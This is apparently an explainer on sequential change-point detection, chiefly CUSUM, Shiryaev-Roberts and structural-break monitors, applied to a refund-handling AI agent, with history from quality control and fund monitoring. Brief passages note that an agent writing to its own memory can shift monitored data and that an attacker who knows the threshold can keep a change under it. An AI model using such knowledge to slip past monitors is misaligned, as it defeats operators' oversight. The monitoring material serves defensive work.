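# Sequential change-point detection for deployed AI agents: CUSUM, structural-break tests and the cost of false alarms

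## What a change detector does and how finance came to use one

Sequential change-point detection is the branch of statistics that detects changes in a process while data from it are still arriving. In a popular book quoted in *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), Keith Devlin and Gary Lorden describe the task as determining that "a definite change has occurred, as opposed to normal fluctuations". Factories have used such detectors for a century and investors for about three decades. Researchers now apply them to AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by calling software tools. The best-known detector is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which adds up evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

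In an invented example, a company runs an agent that handles refunds. The agent makes 500 tool calls a day to look up orders and issue payments. About 2% of the calls fail, an average of ten a day, though some days have six failures and others have fifteen. On day 61 the supplier of the underlying language model replaces it with a new version without telling anyone. The new version gets the format of one kind of request slightly wrong, which raises the failure rate to 3%. The operator now sees daily counts of 13, 17, 11, 16 and 14. Each of those counts also occurred at some point in the first two months, so the chart shows only a slight rise, and she has to decide on which morning to act.

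The daily counts are the *stream*, meaning measurements that arrive in time order. Their distribution while nothing is wrong is the *baseline*, and day 61 is the *change-point*. An alarm on day 40 would be a *false alarm*. An alarm on day 75 would have a *detection delay* of 14 days.

Suppose she acts on any day with 20 or more failures. If nothing has changed and calls fail independently, chance produces such a day about once in 300 days. That figure is the rule's *average run length* (ARL), the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing changes. Once the new model is running, such days come about once in eight, so she waits about eight days on average. Lowering the threshold to 17 failures cuts the wait to about three days but causes a false alarm every five or six weeks. To detect changes sooner without more false alarms, she needs a better way to use the data.

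The *lifetime false-alarm probability* is the chance that a monitor ever alarms if nothing changes. For the 20-failure rule it is 1, and the chance of a false alarm is already roughly two in three within the first year and 97% within three years. Other monitors keep the lifetime probability under a cap. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes one with a 15% cap for a question-answering language model, and in its experiments the false-alarm rate stayed below the cap at every time step. An operator who checks each alarm and restarts the monitor can use the ARL to plan for false alarms, but one who must take the agent out of service for good after an alarm needs the lifetime probability. In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) use "probability of false alarm" for a third quantity, the chance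 that the alarm comes before the change. Computing it requires assuming how likely a change is on each date.

Checking false alarms takes time. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) notes that engineers who get too many also begin to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

The nearest published match to the refund agent comes from medicine. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, simulated the daily performance of a diagnostic model. The measure averaged 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.05, then dropped to 0.83. That drop is smaller than the ordinary variation between days, so it can't be identified from a single day's value. A CUSUM chart with its threshold at four standard deviations caught the drop after 26.5 days on average and gave a false alarm about every 404 days. With the threshold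 at five, the average delay grew to 37 days, but false alarms came about a third as often, every 1,251 days. Checking each day's value separately against fixed upper and lower limits, set to give a false alarm every 404 days, would take about 130 days to catch the drop on the same normally distributed data.

The same researchers also ran a cancer-detection model on real mammograms and, after 60 days, began passing the images through a noise filter. The share of healthy patients whom the model correctly cleared rose from 0.837 to 0.876, and CUSUM flagged the change in about four days. An alarm means that the stream looks different, which may be good or bad. Nobody could have told which it was here from the stream alone, because it held only cancer-free exams, and a filter that also hid tumours would have produced the same chart.

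### Deciding every day and deciding once

In *sequential detection*, the operator decides after each new observation whether a change has already happened, using only the data collected so far. In a *retrospective test*, she analyses a complete data set once. If she waited until day 120, she could compare sixty days before the update with sixty days after it and would have overwhelming evidence of a change, but she would also have let through two months of faulty refunds.

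Rerunning the retrospective test every morning is not a reliable way to monitor for breaks. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, pointed out that a "one-shot" test, repeated each time new data arrive, will signal a nonexistent break with probability one. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far random sums wander. Given enough time, such a sum crosses any fixed multiple of its own standard deviation, so it will eventually exceed a test's fixed critical value.

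Hindsight can invalidate even a single test. *Parameter Instability in Linear Models* gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists "know" that the shock slowed output because they saw the slowdown. A conventional test for a break in 1974 is therefore invalid, because they chose the date after looking at the data. An operator makes the same mistake by noticing more errors, searching the supplier's release notes for an update and then testing for a difference before and after it.

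### From the factory to the fund manager

The operator's 20-failure rule is essentially a Shewhart chart. Walter Shewhart introduced these charts into industrial quality control in the 1920s. They raise an alarm whenever the latest observation falls outside fixed limits. The charts are simple but slow to detect small changes, because they ignore all earlier observations. Aue and Kirch (2024), in *The state of cumulative sum sequential changepoint testing 70 years after Page*, consider them closer to outlier detection than to change detection.

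In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM, which draws on the whole history of the process. It resets its running total to zero whenever the evidence points away from a change, so a long period of good output cannot hide a recent decline. Page also defined the average run length as the number of articles an inspector can expect to sample before acting. It measures the expense of false alarms when output is good and the amount of scrap when output is bad. Page wanted a workable inspection scheme and did not try to prove it optimal. In the 1960s Albert Shiryaev solved a version of the optimality problem with a random change-point, and in 1971 Gary Lorden proved that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case detection delay when false alarms are rare.

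Econometricians came to the problem from regression. They call a lasting change in a model's parameters a *structural break*, much as a factory engineer would say a process has gone out of control. Early tests were retrospective. In 1960 Gregory Chow tested for a break at a date fixed beforehand, and Richard Quandt proposed testing every date and keeping the largest statistic, though for some thirty years nobody had the distribution theory to set a critical value for it. In 1975 Brown, Durbin and Evans instead fitted the regression to the data up to each date, forecast the next value and standardised the forecast error. If the coefficients are stable, these errors average zero and have constant variance (Dufour, 1982), so their running sum should stay near zero. A sum that drifts away from zero suggests a break.

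Brown, Durbin and Evans also called this a CUSUM test, and the shared name still causes confusion. The *econometric CUSUM test* sums errors from the start without resetting and compares the sum with a boundary that changes over time. *Asymptotic Distribution of the Delay Time in Page's Sequential Procedure* (2013) compares Page's version with the "ordinary" sum for monitoring, and finds Page's less sensitive to when the change occurs and how large it is.

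In 1996, Chu and colleagues turned the econometric test into a monitor, with boundaries that limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Their work began a tradition, reviewed by Aue and Kirch, of controlling that probability instead of the run lengths that quality engineers had controlled. According to *TWIN* (2025), researchers in this tradition have worked more on holding the false-alarm level than on power or speed of detection. For retrospective analysis, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron showed in papers of 1998 and 2003 how to date several breaks in one data set at once.

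Finance borrowed from both lines of work. Yashchin, Philips and Stein (1997), in *Monitoring Active Portfolios Using Statistical Process Control*, applied the factory method to fund managers, tracking their returns over a benchmark instead of measurements of a product. The method appealed because it was fast. People in the industry often say that it takes 40 years to establish whether an active portfolio beats its benchmark. That is about right for ordinary significance testing, since a manager whose yearly excess return averages 0.3 of its standard deviation needs some 44 years before the average stands two standard errors above zero. CUSUM needs 40 months to detect a manager who merely matches the benchmark, according to a summary of the trio's later work by Yashchin, a statistician at IBM. CUSUM raises some false alarms in that time, whereas the 40-year figure is for near-certainty about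 skill, but the faster method is more useful to an investor deciding whom to examine next. Morgan Stanley Investment Management's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) still cites it in advice on when to drop a manager.

### The stream an agent produces

A fund manager produces one return a month, while an agent leaves a log of everything it does. An operator can extract many data streams from that log, with one value per step, per day or per *episode* (one complete run of the agent on one task).

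| Part of the log | Example of a measurement | A change that would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Average length of a request | A new group of users arrives |
| Tool calls | Calls per task | A new model version plans differently |
| Tool results | Share of calls that fail | A supplier alters a tool's interface |
| Outputs | Refusal rate | The developer tightens the refusal policy |
| Scores | Average mark from a *judge*, a language model that scores another model's output | The judge itself gets an update |

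Judge scores are the most common choice in practice, according to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026). *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single agent episode, to a measure of how surprising each log channel is compared with healthy runs.

The refund agent's failures might rise because the model changed, because the payment service changed, because customers began asking about a product that the order database lacks, or because someone edited the documents that the agent retrieves. The agent's memory can also change. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that keeps a persistent memory and can update its own knowledge base. Such an agent may start to behave differently even though nobody has modified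 it.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, puts the monitoring problem in formal terms. It is a position paper without experiments, so its contribution is the formulation. Each completed interaction is a record $X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t)$, made up of the prompt or context, the model's response, and any feedback from a user, tool or environment. A scoring rule turns the record into a number $Z_t$, and these numbers form the stream. In the simplest model $Z_t$ follows a distribution $F_0$, the baseline, before an unknown change-point $\kappa$, and a different distribution $F_1$ from then on. The monitor computes a statistic $W_t$ from the data so far and alarms when it first exceeds a threshold $b$:

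$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(Z_1, \dots, Z_t) > b\}.$$

The subscript $\infty$ means that the change never occurs. In symbols, the average run length is $\mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau]$, the lifetime false-alarm probability is $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\tau < \infty)$, and the detection delay is $\tau - \kappa$ for an alarm at or after the change.

Xie doubts that the simplest model fits. A user's next prompt depends on the last answer, and a tool's reply shapes the step after it, so the records are not independent draws. Xie prefers to define the change as one in the distribution of $Z_t$ *given the past*. The figure of one false alarm in 300 days assumed that calls fail independently. If the agent retries a broken order twelve times, one fault becomes twelve failures, bad days become more common, and the true run length is shorter than calculated.

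### What the classical guarantees assume

The classical results assume that the baseline is stable, that the change comes from outside, and that it persists, but a deployed agent can violate all three assumptions.

A stable baseline means that $F_0$ does not change until something goes wrong, and that the operator knows $F_0$ or can estimate it. Classical procedures usually set their thresholds by assuming that $F_0$ is known or has a simple form, which *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* describes as impractical for the text that generative systems receive and produce. The problem is worse for agents that learn. In simulations by Helm and colleagues, agents that kept updating their memories drifted outside limits set from their own earlier behaviour and triggered repeated alarms, although nothing had gone wrong.

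In a factory, the cause of a change, such as a worn drill bit, does not respond to the control chart. Lorden's criterion allows for the worst possible timing by taking the largest delay over every change-point and every history before it, but the distribution after the change remains fixed. An agent that writes to its own memory, or whose outputs return as inputs, can change the monitored data through its own actions. An attacker who knows the threshold can choose a change small enough to stay under it.

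Average delay is a sensible measure only if the change lasts until it is detected. Suppose the supplier of the refund agent's model notices the formatting fault and withdraws the update after three days. The 20-failure rule, with its average wait of eight days, has about one chance in three of alarming in that time. Halme and Koivunen report that Tartakovsky and colleagues have adapted a CUSUM-like statistic to changes that show only for a limited period. For such changes, an operator needs to know the chance of an alarm before the period ends.

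## How to run a CUSUM and read its guarantees

CUSUM keeps a running total of the evidence for a change, which builds up from day to day if the change lasts. Suppose the operator of the refund agent wants to catch a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3%. A failed call is 1.5 times as likely at 3% as at 2%, and a successful call is 0.99 times as likely. The operator takes the logarithms of these ratios to get scores she can add: about +0.405 for each failure and −0.010 for each success. A day with 15 failures in 500 calls scores +1.1, and a day with the usual 10 scores −1.0.

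Statisticians call such a score a log-likelihood ratio. If $f_0$ is the density of an observation under the baseline (for counts, its probability) and $f_1$ the density after the change, the observation $x_t$ scores

$$\ell_t = \log \frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}.$$

If the operator knew on which day the fault began, she would add up the scores from that day on. Since she doesn't, she can try every possible starting day and keep the largest total. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, derive CUSUM in this way, as a maximum-likelihood rule. The work is lighter than it sounds, because the best starting day stays the same until the total falls below zero, and then it moves to the next day. The operator therefore needs to store only one number:

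$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ell_t), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

She raises an alarm the first time $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Starting from zero on day 60, the daily counts of 13, 17, 11, 16 and 14 failures take $S_t$ to 0.3, 2.2, 1.7, 3.2 and 3.9.

Without the reset at zero, the sum would fall by about one a day while the agent works well, reaching about −58 after 60 normal days. The fault adds about 1.1 a day, so the sum would take more than seven weeks just to return to zero.

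For measurements that are roughly normal, most charts use a simpler form. The operator first standardises each value, $y_t = (x_t - \mu_0)/\sigma_0$, where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the baseline mean and standard deviation. If the change raises the mean by $\delta$ standard deviations and leaves the spread alone, the log-likelihood ratio is $\delta(y_t - \delta/2)$. Dividing by $\delta$ gives

$$S^+_t = \max(0,\; S^+_{t-1} + y_t - k), \qquad k = \delta/2.$$

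The constant $k$ is the *allowance*, half the shift the operator wants to detect. The bell curves before and after the shift cross at $k$, so a value above $k$ is evidence for the change and a value below it is evidence against. A second sum, $S^-_t = \max(0,\; S^-_{t-1} - y_t - k)$, detects a fall in the mean. The two-sided chart runs both sums and raises an alarm when either exceeds $h$.

### A run by hand

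The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through simulated data with a baseline mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The mean is about 1.3 standard deviations higher from the eighth observation on. The chart uses $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

| Observation | Value | Standardised | Upward sum | Downward sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 0 |
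| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 | 0 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 | 0 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 | 0 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 | 0 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 | 0 |

In the second row, the new value is 1.24 and the allowance is 0.5, so the upward sum rises from 0 to 0 + 1.24 − 0.5 = 0.74. The downward sum was 1.46, and 1.46 − 1.24 − 0.5 is negative, so it resets to zero.

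The largest value before the alarm is the fourth, which comes before the change. It raises the upward sum to 2.13, and three ordinary values then bring the sum back almost to zero. From the eighth observation on, every value is smaller than the fourth but above the allowance. The sum is just below the threshold at observation 11 and crosses it at observation 12, the fifth after the change. A Shewhart chart with limits at three standard deviations gives no alarm on these data.

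### What the threshold buys

In 1985 the statistician David Siegmund published a formula that gives both the average run length and the average delay of such a chart. Lecture notes by Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, describe it as quite accurate for allowances up to about one standard deviation. For a one-sided chart on independent normal data it reads

$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{-2Db} + 2Db - 1}{2D^2}, \qquad D = \text{true shift} - k, \qquad b = h + 1.166.$$

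The 1.166 is a correction for overshoot: the sum moves in jumps and lands past the threshold, or past zero, instead of exactly on it. With a true shift of zero, $D = -k$ and the formula gives the average run length. With the shift that the operator wants to catch, it gives the average number of observations up to the alarm, counted from a sum of zero. If $D$ is exactly zero, the formula reduces to $b^2$. For $k = 0.5$ the results are:

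| Threshold $h$ | ARL with no change | Average delay for a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 2,570 | 12.3 |
| 7 | 7,020 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 19,100 | 16.3 |

Each extra unit of threshold multiplies the average time between false alarms by about 2.7 and adds two observations to the detection delay. No other setting of the chart reduces false alarms so much for so little extra delay. Before a change, the average step is half a unit down, so the sum climbs high only after a series of unusual values, and the series needed becomes about 2.7 times rarer with each extra unit. After the change, the average step is half a unit up, so each extra unit takes two more observations to reach. By raising the threshold four units, an operator who takes one measurement a day can go from a false alarm every eleven months to one every 52 years and wait only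 eight days longer to detect a real change.

The ARL is measured in observations, so its length in days depends on how many observations the stream produces per day. With one observation per tool call and 500 calls a day, 19,100 observations take about 38 days.

A two-sided chart can raise a false alarm from either sum. Bourazas gives a rule, shown by Van Dobben de Bruyn in 1968, that the reciprocals of the two sums' ARLs add up to the reciprocal of the chart's ARL. If both sums have the same ARL, the chart's ARL is therefore half as long, which at $h = 5$ means 469 instead of 938. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports a numerically calculated value of 465, so the approximation is off by less than one percent. To get a two-sided ARL of 200, an operator has to set each side for 400, which at $k = 0.5$ means a threshold of 4.17.

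### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Siegmund's formula describes CUSUM, but it leaves open whether some other rule could detect the change sooner with equally rare false alarms. To answer that, one first has to fix what "sooner" means, since a rule can be quick for changes on some dates and slow for others. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, judged each rule by its worst case:

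$$\sup_{\kappa}\; \operatorname{ess\,sup}\; \mathbb{E}_{\kappa}\!\left[(\tau - \kappa)^+ \mid X_1, \dots, X_{\kappa-1}\right].$$

This is the largest expected delay over all change-points $\kappa$ and all earlier histories. The "ess sup" is a maximum that ignores histories of probability zero. Lorden asked how small this delay can be among all rules whose ARL is at least a chosen $\gamma$.

The CUSUM sum cannot fall below zero, so the detection delay is longest when the change arrives with the sum at zero. The delays in the table above are therefore worst-case figures. Once a chart has been running for some time, its sum is usually a little above zero, which shortens the average delay. For a two-sided chart with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$, R Documentation's *xcusum.ad* quotes an average delay of 7.7 observations from a 1986 study by Crosier, compared with 8.3 when the sum starts at zero.

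Lorden's argument starts from a simpler problem, described by Bartroff and Tartakovsky, of testing for a change present from the first observation onward. Lorden's rule starts a new copy of such a test at every observation and raises an alarm as soon as any copy does. Lorden proved that if each copy has a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$, the rule has an ARL of at least $1/\alpha$, and that it detects a change present from the start no more slowly, on average, than the single test. CUSUM is such a rule, because it tracks the largest of the sums started at each observation. If nothing changes, a single sum of log-likelihood ratios has a probability of at most $1/\gamma$ of ever reaching $\log \gamma$. A CUSUM on log-likelihood ratios with threshold $h = \log \gamma$ therefore has an ARL of at least $\gamma$, so the operator can set the threshold without simulation.

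The delay depends on how fast the sum climbs after the change. Its average step is

$$I = \mathbb{E}_1\!\left[\log \frac{f_1(X)}{f_0(X)}\right],$$

the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the changed distribution from the baseline, or the average evidence per observation that separates the two. A sum that climbs $I$ per observation needs about $\log\gamma / I$ observations to reach $\log\gamma$. Lorden proved that this is CUSUM's worst-case delay when $\gamma$ is large, and that no rule with the same limit on false alarms can beat it by more than a vanishing fraction. For a normal mean that shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, $I = \delta^2/2$, so a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect.

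The gap can become a vanishing fraction of the delay without shrinking in absolute terms. For a shift of one standard deviation and an ARL of 938, the formula gives a delay of 13.7 observations, while Siegmund's gives 10.3. At an ARL of 19,100, they give 19.7 and 16.3. The difference stays near 3.4 observations, so it is negligible only when the delay is long. The threshold $\log\gamma$ is also conservative. For this shift, a threshold of 5 guarantees an ARL of at least 148, but the actual ARL is about six times that.

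Once the refund agent's failure rate is 3%, each day's calls provide an average of 1.1 units of evidence. To match the 300-day ARL of the 20-failure rule, the operator can set the threshold at $\log 300 = 5.7$. The sum is 3.9 after the five days of counts above, and two more days with 15 failures each would bring it above the threshold on day 67. With this threshold, the average detection delay is about six days, compared with eight under the old rule, and false alarms are several times rarer than she asked for. If she lowers the threshold until the ARL is about 300 days, the average delay drops to between four and five days, which cuts the old rule's delay nearly in half using the same counts.

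*Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) showed that $\gamma$ need not be large. For any ARL, a CUSUM with its threshold set to give exactly that ARL has the smallest possible worst-case delay under Lorden's criterion, even compared with rules that store the entire history of the stream.

Bourazas states the theorem too broadly, saying that CUSUM has the shortest delay of all charts with a given ARL. The "head start" that Lucas and Crosier proposed in 1982 is a counterexample. It begins each sum at $h/2$ instead of zero. If a shift of one standard deviation is already present when monitoring begins, the average delay of a two-sided chart with $h = 5$ falls from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the ARL falls only from 465 to 430. The theorem still holds because the worst case for the modified chart is a change that occurs later, when the sum is at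 zero and the head start has no effect. An operator who has just repaired and restarted an agent has good reason to use a head start, since the most likely problem is that the repair failed.

Many statisticians have found Lorden's criterion too pessimistic. In 1985, Moshe Pollak proposed a milder one, which averages over the histories before the change instead of taking the worst. Moustakides later showed in *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) that Lorden's criterion is the right one if the time of the change may depend on the data so far, as it would with an opponent who watches the data and strikes at the worst time. Pollak's fits an opponent who knows how the detector performs but cannot see the data.

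The optimality proof assumes that observations are independent and that they follow one known distribution before the change and another known one after it. When successive observations depend on each other, the run length can be far from its intended value. According to Bourazas, a chart designed for an ARL of 200 has an ARL of 38 when neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.5. In 1998 Tze Leung Lai partly addressed this problem by replacing the densities with conditional ones, which give the probability of each observation given all earlier ones. The threshold $\log\gamma$ then still guarantees an ARL of $\gamma$, and under further conditions the delay is still the shortest possible when false alarms are rare. Xie had this kind of modification in mind for language models, but the operator must know those conditional distributions, which is much harder than knowing a mean and a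 standard deviation.

The operator usually has to estimate the baseline from a limited record, which introduces errors, and also has to guess the size of the shift in distribution. Lorden's formula fails against an attacker who picks ever smaller shifts as the operator demands a longer ARL, as Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) point out in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*.

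### The cost of a wrong guess

The allowance sets the size of shift for which the chart works best. The next table compares the average delays of three charts, designed for shifts of 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations. Their thresholds of 8.5, 5 and 2.6 give each chart an ARL of about 938. Both the ARLs and the delays are calculated with Siegmund's formula.

| True shift | Designed for 0.5 ($k = 0.25$) | Designed for 1 ($k = 0.5$) | Designed for 2 ($k = 1$) |
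|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 | 38 | 77 |
| 1 | 11.9 | 10.3 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

Underestimating the shift delays detection only slightly. The chart designed for a shift of half a standard deviation needs two more observations than the best chart, whether the actual shift is two or four times as large as expected. Overestimating the shift can more than double the delay, from 31 observations to 77.

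The damage is worst when the true shift is smaller than the allowance, which is half the guessed shift. The average step then remains negative after the change, so only a chance run of high values can raise an alarm, and the delay grows exponentially with the threshold, just as the ARL does. With $k = 0.5$ and a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, raising $h$ from 5 to 8 lengthens the average delay from 142 observations to 738. The favourable trade-off described above exists only for shifts larger than the allowance.

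The operator can also guess the wrong kind of change. Bourazas considers an upward chart with an ARL of 200. If the mean falls by a quarter of a standard deviation, the average time to an alarm rises to 970 observations, so the chart is even less likely to alarm than if nothing had changed. If the mean stays the same but the standard deviation doubles, the chart alarms after about 15 observations, and an operator who reads that alarm as a rise in the mean will look for the wrong fault.

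Lorden's paper already included a method for shifts of unknown size. This *generalised likelihood ratio* version of CUSUM searches over every possible starting date and size of shift, and keeps the best-fitting combination. When false alarms are rare, its delay for each size is close to $\log\gamma/I$, as if the operator had known the size in advance. A *mixture* version achieves the same by averaging the likelihood ratio over a range of sizes, with weights chosen in advance. Neither version can be updated from a single running number, so both must revisit old observations. Lai showed that a window of recent observations is enough, provided its length suits the chosen ARL. In papers of 2005 and 2008, Lorden and Pollak proposed methods that need less computation, scoring each new observation with a shift size estimated from the earlier ones.

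It is simpler to design for the least favourable case. If the mean may rise by any amount above some minimum, that case is a rise of exactly the minimum. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that this robust rule keeps the one-line recursion and, at moderate false-alarm rates, can be significantly better than the generalised likelihood ratio for some sizes of shift. For most operators, the sensible choice is to use half the smallest shift worth investigating as the allowance. The first column of the table shows how little performance this sacrifices when the real shift is larger.

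### How other charts compare

The Shewhart chart, which has fixed limits, is an extreme case of a CUSUM. An upward CUSUM with a threshold of zero and an allowance of three standard deviations alarms whenever a single observation is more than three standard deviations above the mean, and it carries nothing over to the next observation. A CUSUM's allowance is half the shift it is designed to detect, so the chart is optimal for a shift of six standard deviations, as Bourazas notes.

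An *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) lies between the two. It updates a running average by $z_t = \lambda y_t + (1-\lambda) z_{t-1}$, so that older values count less and less, and it alarms when the average leaves a band around zero. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average run lengths for two-sided versions of all three:

| Shift in standard deviations | CUSUM ($k = 0.5$, $h = 5$) | EWMA ($\lambda = 0.2$) | Fixed limits at 3 |
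|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Fixed limits take more than four times as long as CUSUM to detect a shift of one standard deviation, even though they also give more false alarms. SAS's *XCHART Statement* quotes the same factor of four from a 1976 paper by Lucas. At three standard deviations, fixed limits are faster, so many practitioners run a Shewhart chart alongside the CUSUM. The second chart adds false alarms, so both thresholds need to be slightly higher.

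CUSUM and the EWMA perform about equally well in the table, and in the hand-worked example the EWMA alarmed two observations earlier, at the tenth. But the table assumes that the EWMA is at zero when the change occurs. Because the EWMA has no reset, a run of low values before the change leaves it below zero, and an upward shift must first bring it back up. CUSUM's upward sum cannot fall below zero, so it does better in the worst case.

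The *Shiryaev-Roberts rule* is a closer rival. Like CUSUM, it considers every possible starting date, but it adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them, where CUSUM keeps only the largest. It too needs a single running number:

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\,\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}, \qquad R_0 = 0,$$

and a threshold of $\gamma$ guarantees an ARL of at least $\gamma$. In 2009 Pollak and Tartakovsky proved it optimal for a different purpose, in which the operator restarts the detector after each false alarm and the real change comes only after many of them. This describes the person in charge of a refund agent rather better than Lorden's criterion does, since she expects to check and dismiss a good number of alarms before a supplier breaks something.

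The choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts seldom matters in practice. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) computed both kinds of delay for a shift in a normal mean. Each rule had the shorter delay on its own criterion, but the difference was significant only for small shifts. An operator who expects small changes late in a long deployment has some reason to prefer Shiryaev-Roberts. Otherwise CUSUM is easier to set up, because tables and software for its thresholds are widely available.

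## What monitoring asset returns teaches about repeated testing

Page designed CUSUM to run indefinitely. Economists and investors more often start with a significance test meant to be used once, and the obvious way to monitor a fund is to rerun that test whenever a new return arrives. If nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty. Across twenty independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

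Tests on a growing record are not independent, because today's data include all of yesterday's. This overlap slows the build-up of false alarms but does not stop it. If the investor tests the average of all the data so far after each of twenty equal batches, the chance of a false alarm is about 25%, and after a thousand batches it is just over half. The law of the iterated logarithm explains both the slow build-up and why a false alarm is eventually certain. A sum of $n$ independent observations with mean zero and variance one has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$, but it repeatedly comes close to $\sqrt{2n \log\log n}$, or $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$ standard deviations. This multiple is only 2.0 after a thousand observations and 2.3 after a million, but it grows without limit, so the sum eventually crosses any fixed threshold. A z-test on a rolling window of judge scores, rerun every day, is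 also certain to give a false alarm eventually.

Many one-off tests also cannot find a recent break. Tests for a break at an unknown date search only a trimmed range of dates (Casini and Perron, 2018, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*). They typically need 10% to 15% of the observations to lie after the break (Groen, Kapetanios and Price, 2009, *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*). In a year of daily returns, that excludes roughly the last five to eight weeks.

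### A boundary that widens with time

Chu and colleagues kept the significance level but applied it to the whole life of the monitor. The investor begins with a training sample of $m$ observations in which she is confident nothing changed. The procedure does not check this, and if the training sample already contains a break, the guarantee fails.

She then computes standardised forecast errors, as in the test of Brown, Durbin and Evans. For a stream with a constant mean, the forecast is the average so far, $\bar y_{t-1}$, and the standardised error is

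$$w_t = \frac{y_t - \bar y_{t-1}}{\sqrt{1 + 1/(t-1)}}.$$

The denominator allows for the uncertainty in the average, which shrinks as the record grows. If she has explanatory variables, such as the return on the market, she forecasts from a regression fitted to the data up to $t-1$.

From the end of the training sample onward, she adds up these errors. Otto and Breitung (2021), in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, write the rule for raising an alarm in a form equivalent to

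$$\left|\frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{m}}\sum_{i=m+1}^{t} w_i\right| > \sqrt{r\,(\log r - \log \alpha^2)}, \qquad r = t/m.$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated standard deviation of the errors, and $\alpha$ is the highest lifetime false-alarm probability she will accept. The term $-\log\alpha^2$ equals 5.99 when $\alpha$ is 5% and 4.61 when it is 10%.

The boundary comes from a result that Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund published in 1970. If nothing changes, the scaled sum behaves like a Brownian motion $W$, the continuous version of a random walk. Consider the quantity

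$$M = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{W^2}{2r}\right),$$

which is an average of likelihood ratios over shifts of many sizes in both directions. Its expected value stays at 1 while nothing changes, so the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Setting $M = 1/\alpha$ and solving for $W$ gives the boundary.

The next table shows the 5% boundary as the record grows. The last column is the boundary divided by the standard deviation of the sum at that point, $\sqrt{r-1}$.

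| Length of record ÷ training sample | Boundary | Boundary in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 32.5 | 3.3 |

A single test at the 5% level has a threshold of 1.96 standard deviations. An investor who wants to check returns as often and for as long as she likes needs a threshold of a little over three for most of the monitoring period and a far higher one at the beginning.

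Chu and colleagues also proposed a *fluctuation test*, which re-estimates the coefficients with each new observation and compares them with those from the training sample. Its boundary is $\sqrt{r(r-1)\,[a^2 + \log(r/(r-1))]}$, with $a^2 = 7.78$ for a 5% cap and 6.25 for 10%. In another version of their CUSUM monitor, the sum includes the errors from the training sample. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2011) object in *Sequential Testing with Uniformly Distributed Size* that this sum is already random when monitoring begins, even though the investor has assumed that the training period was stable.

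### A capped lifetime or a long time between alarms

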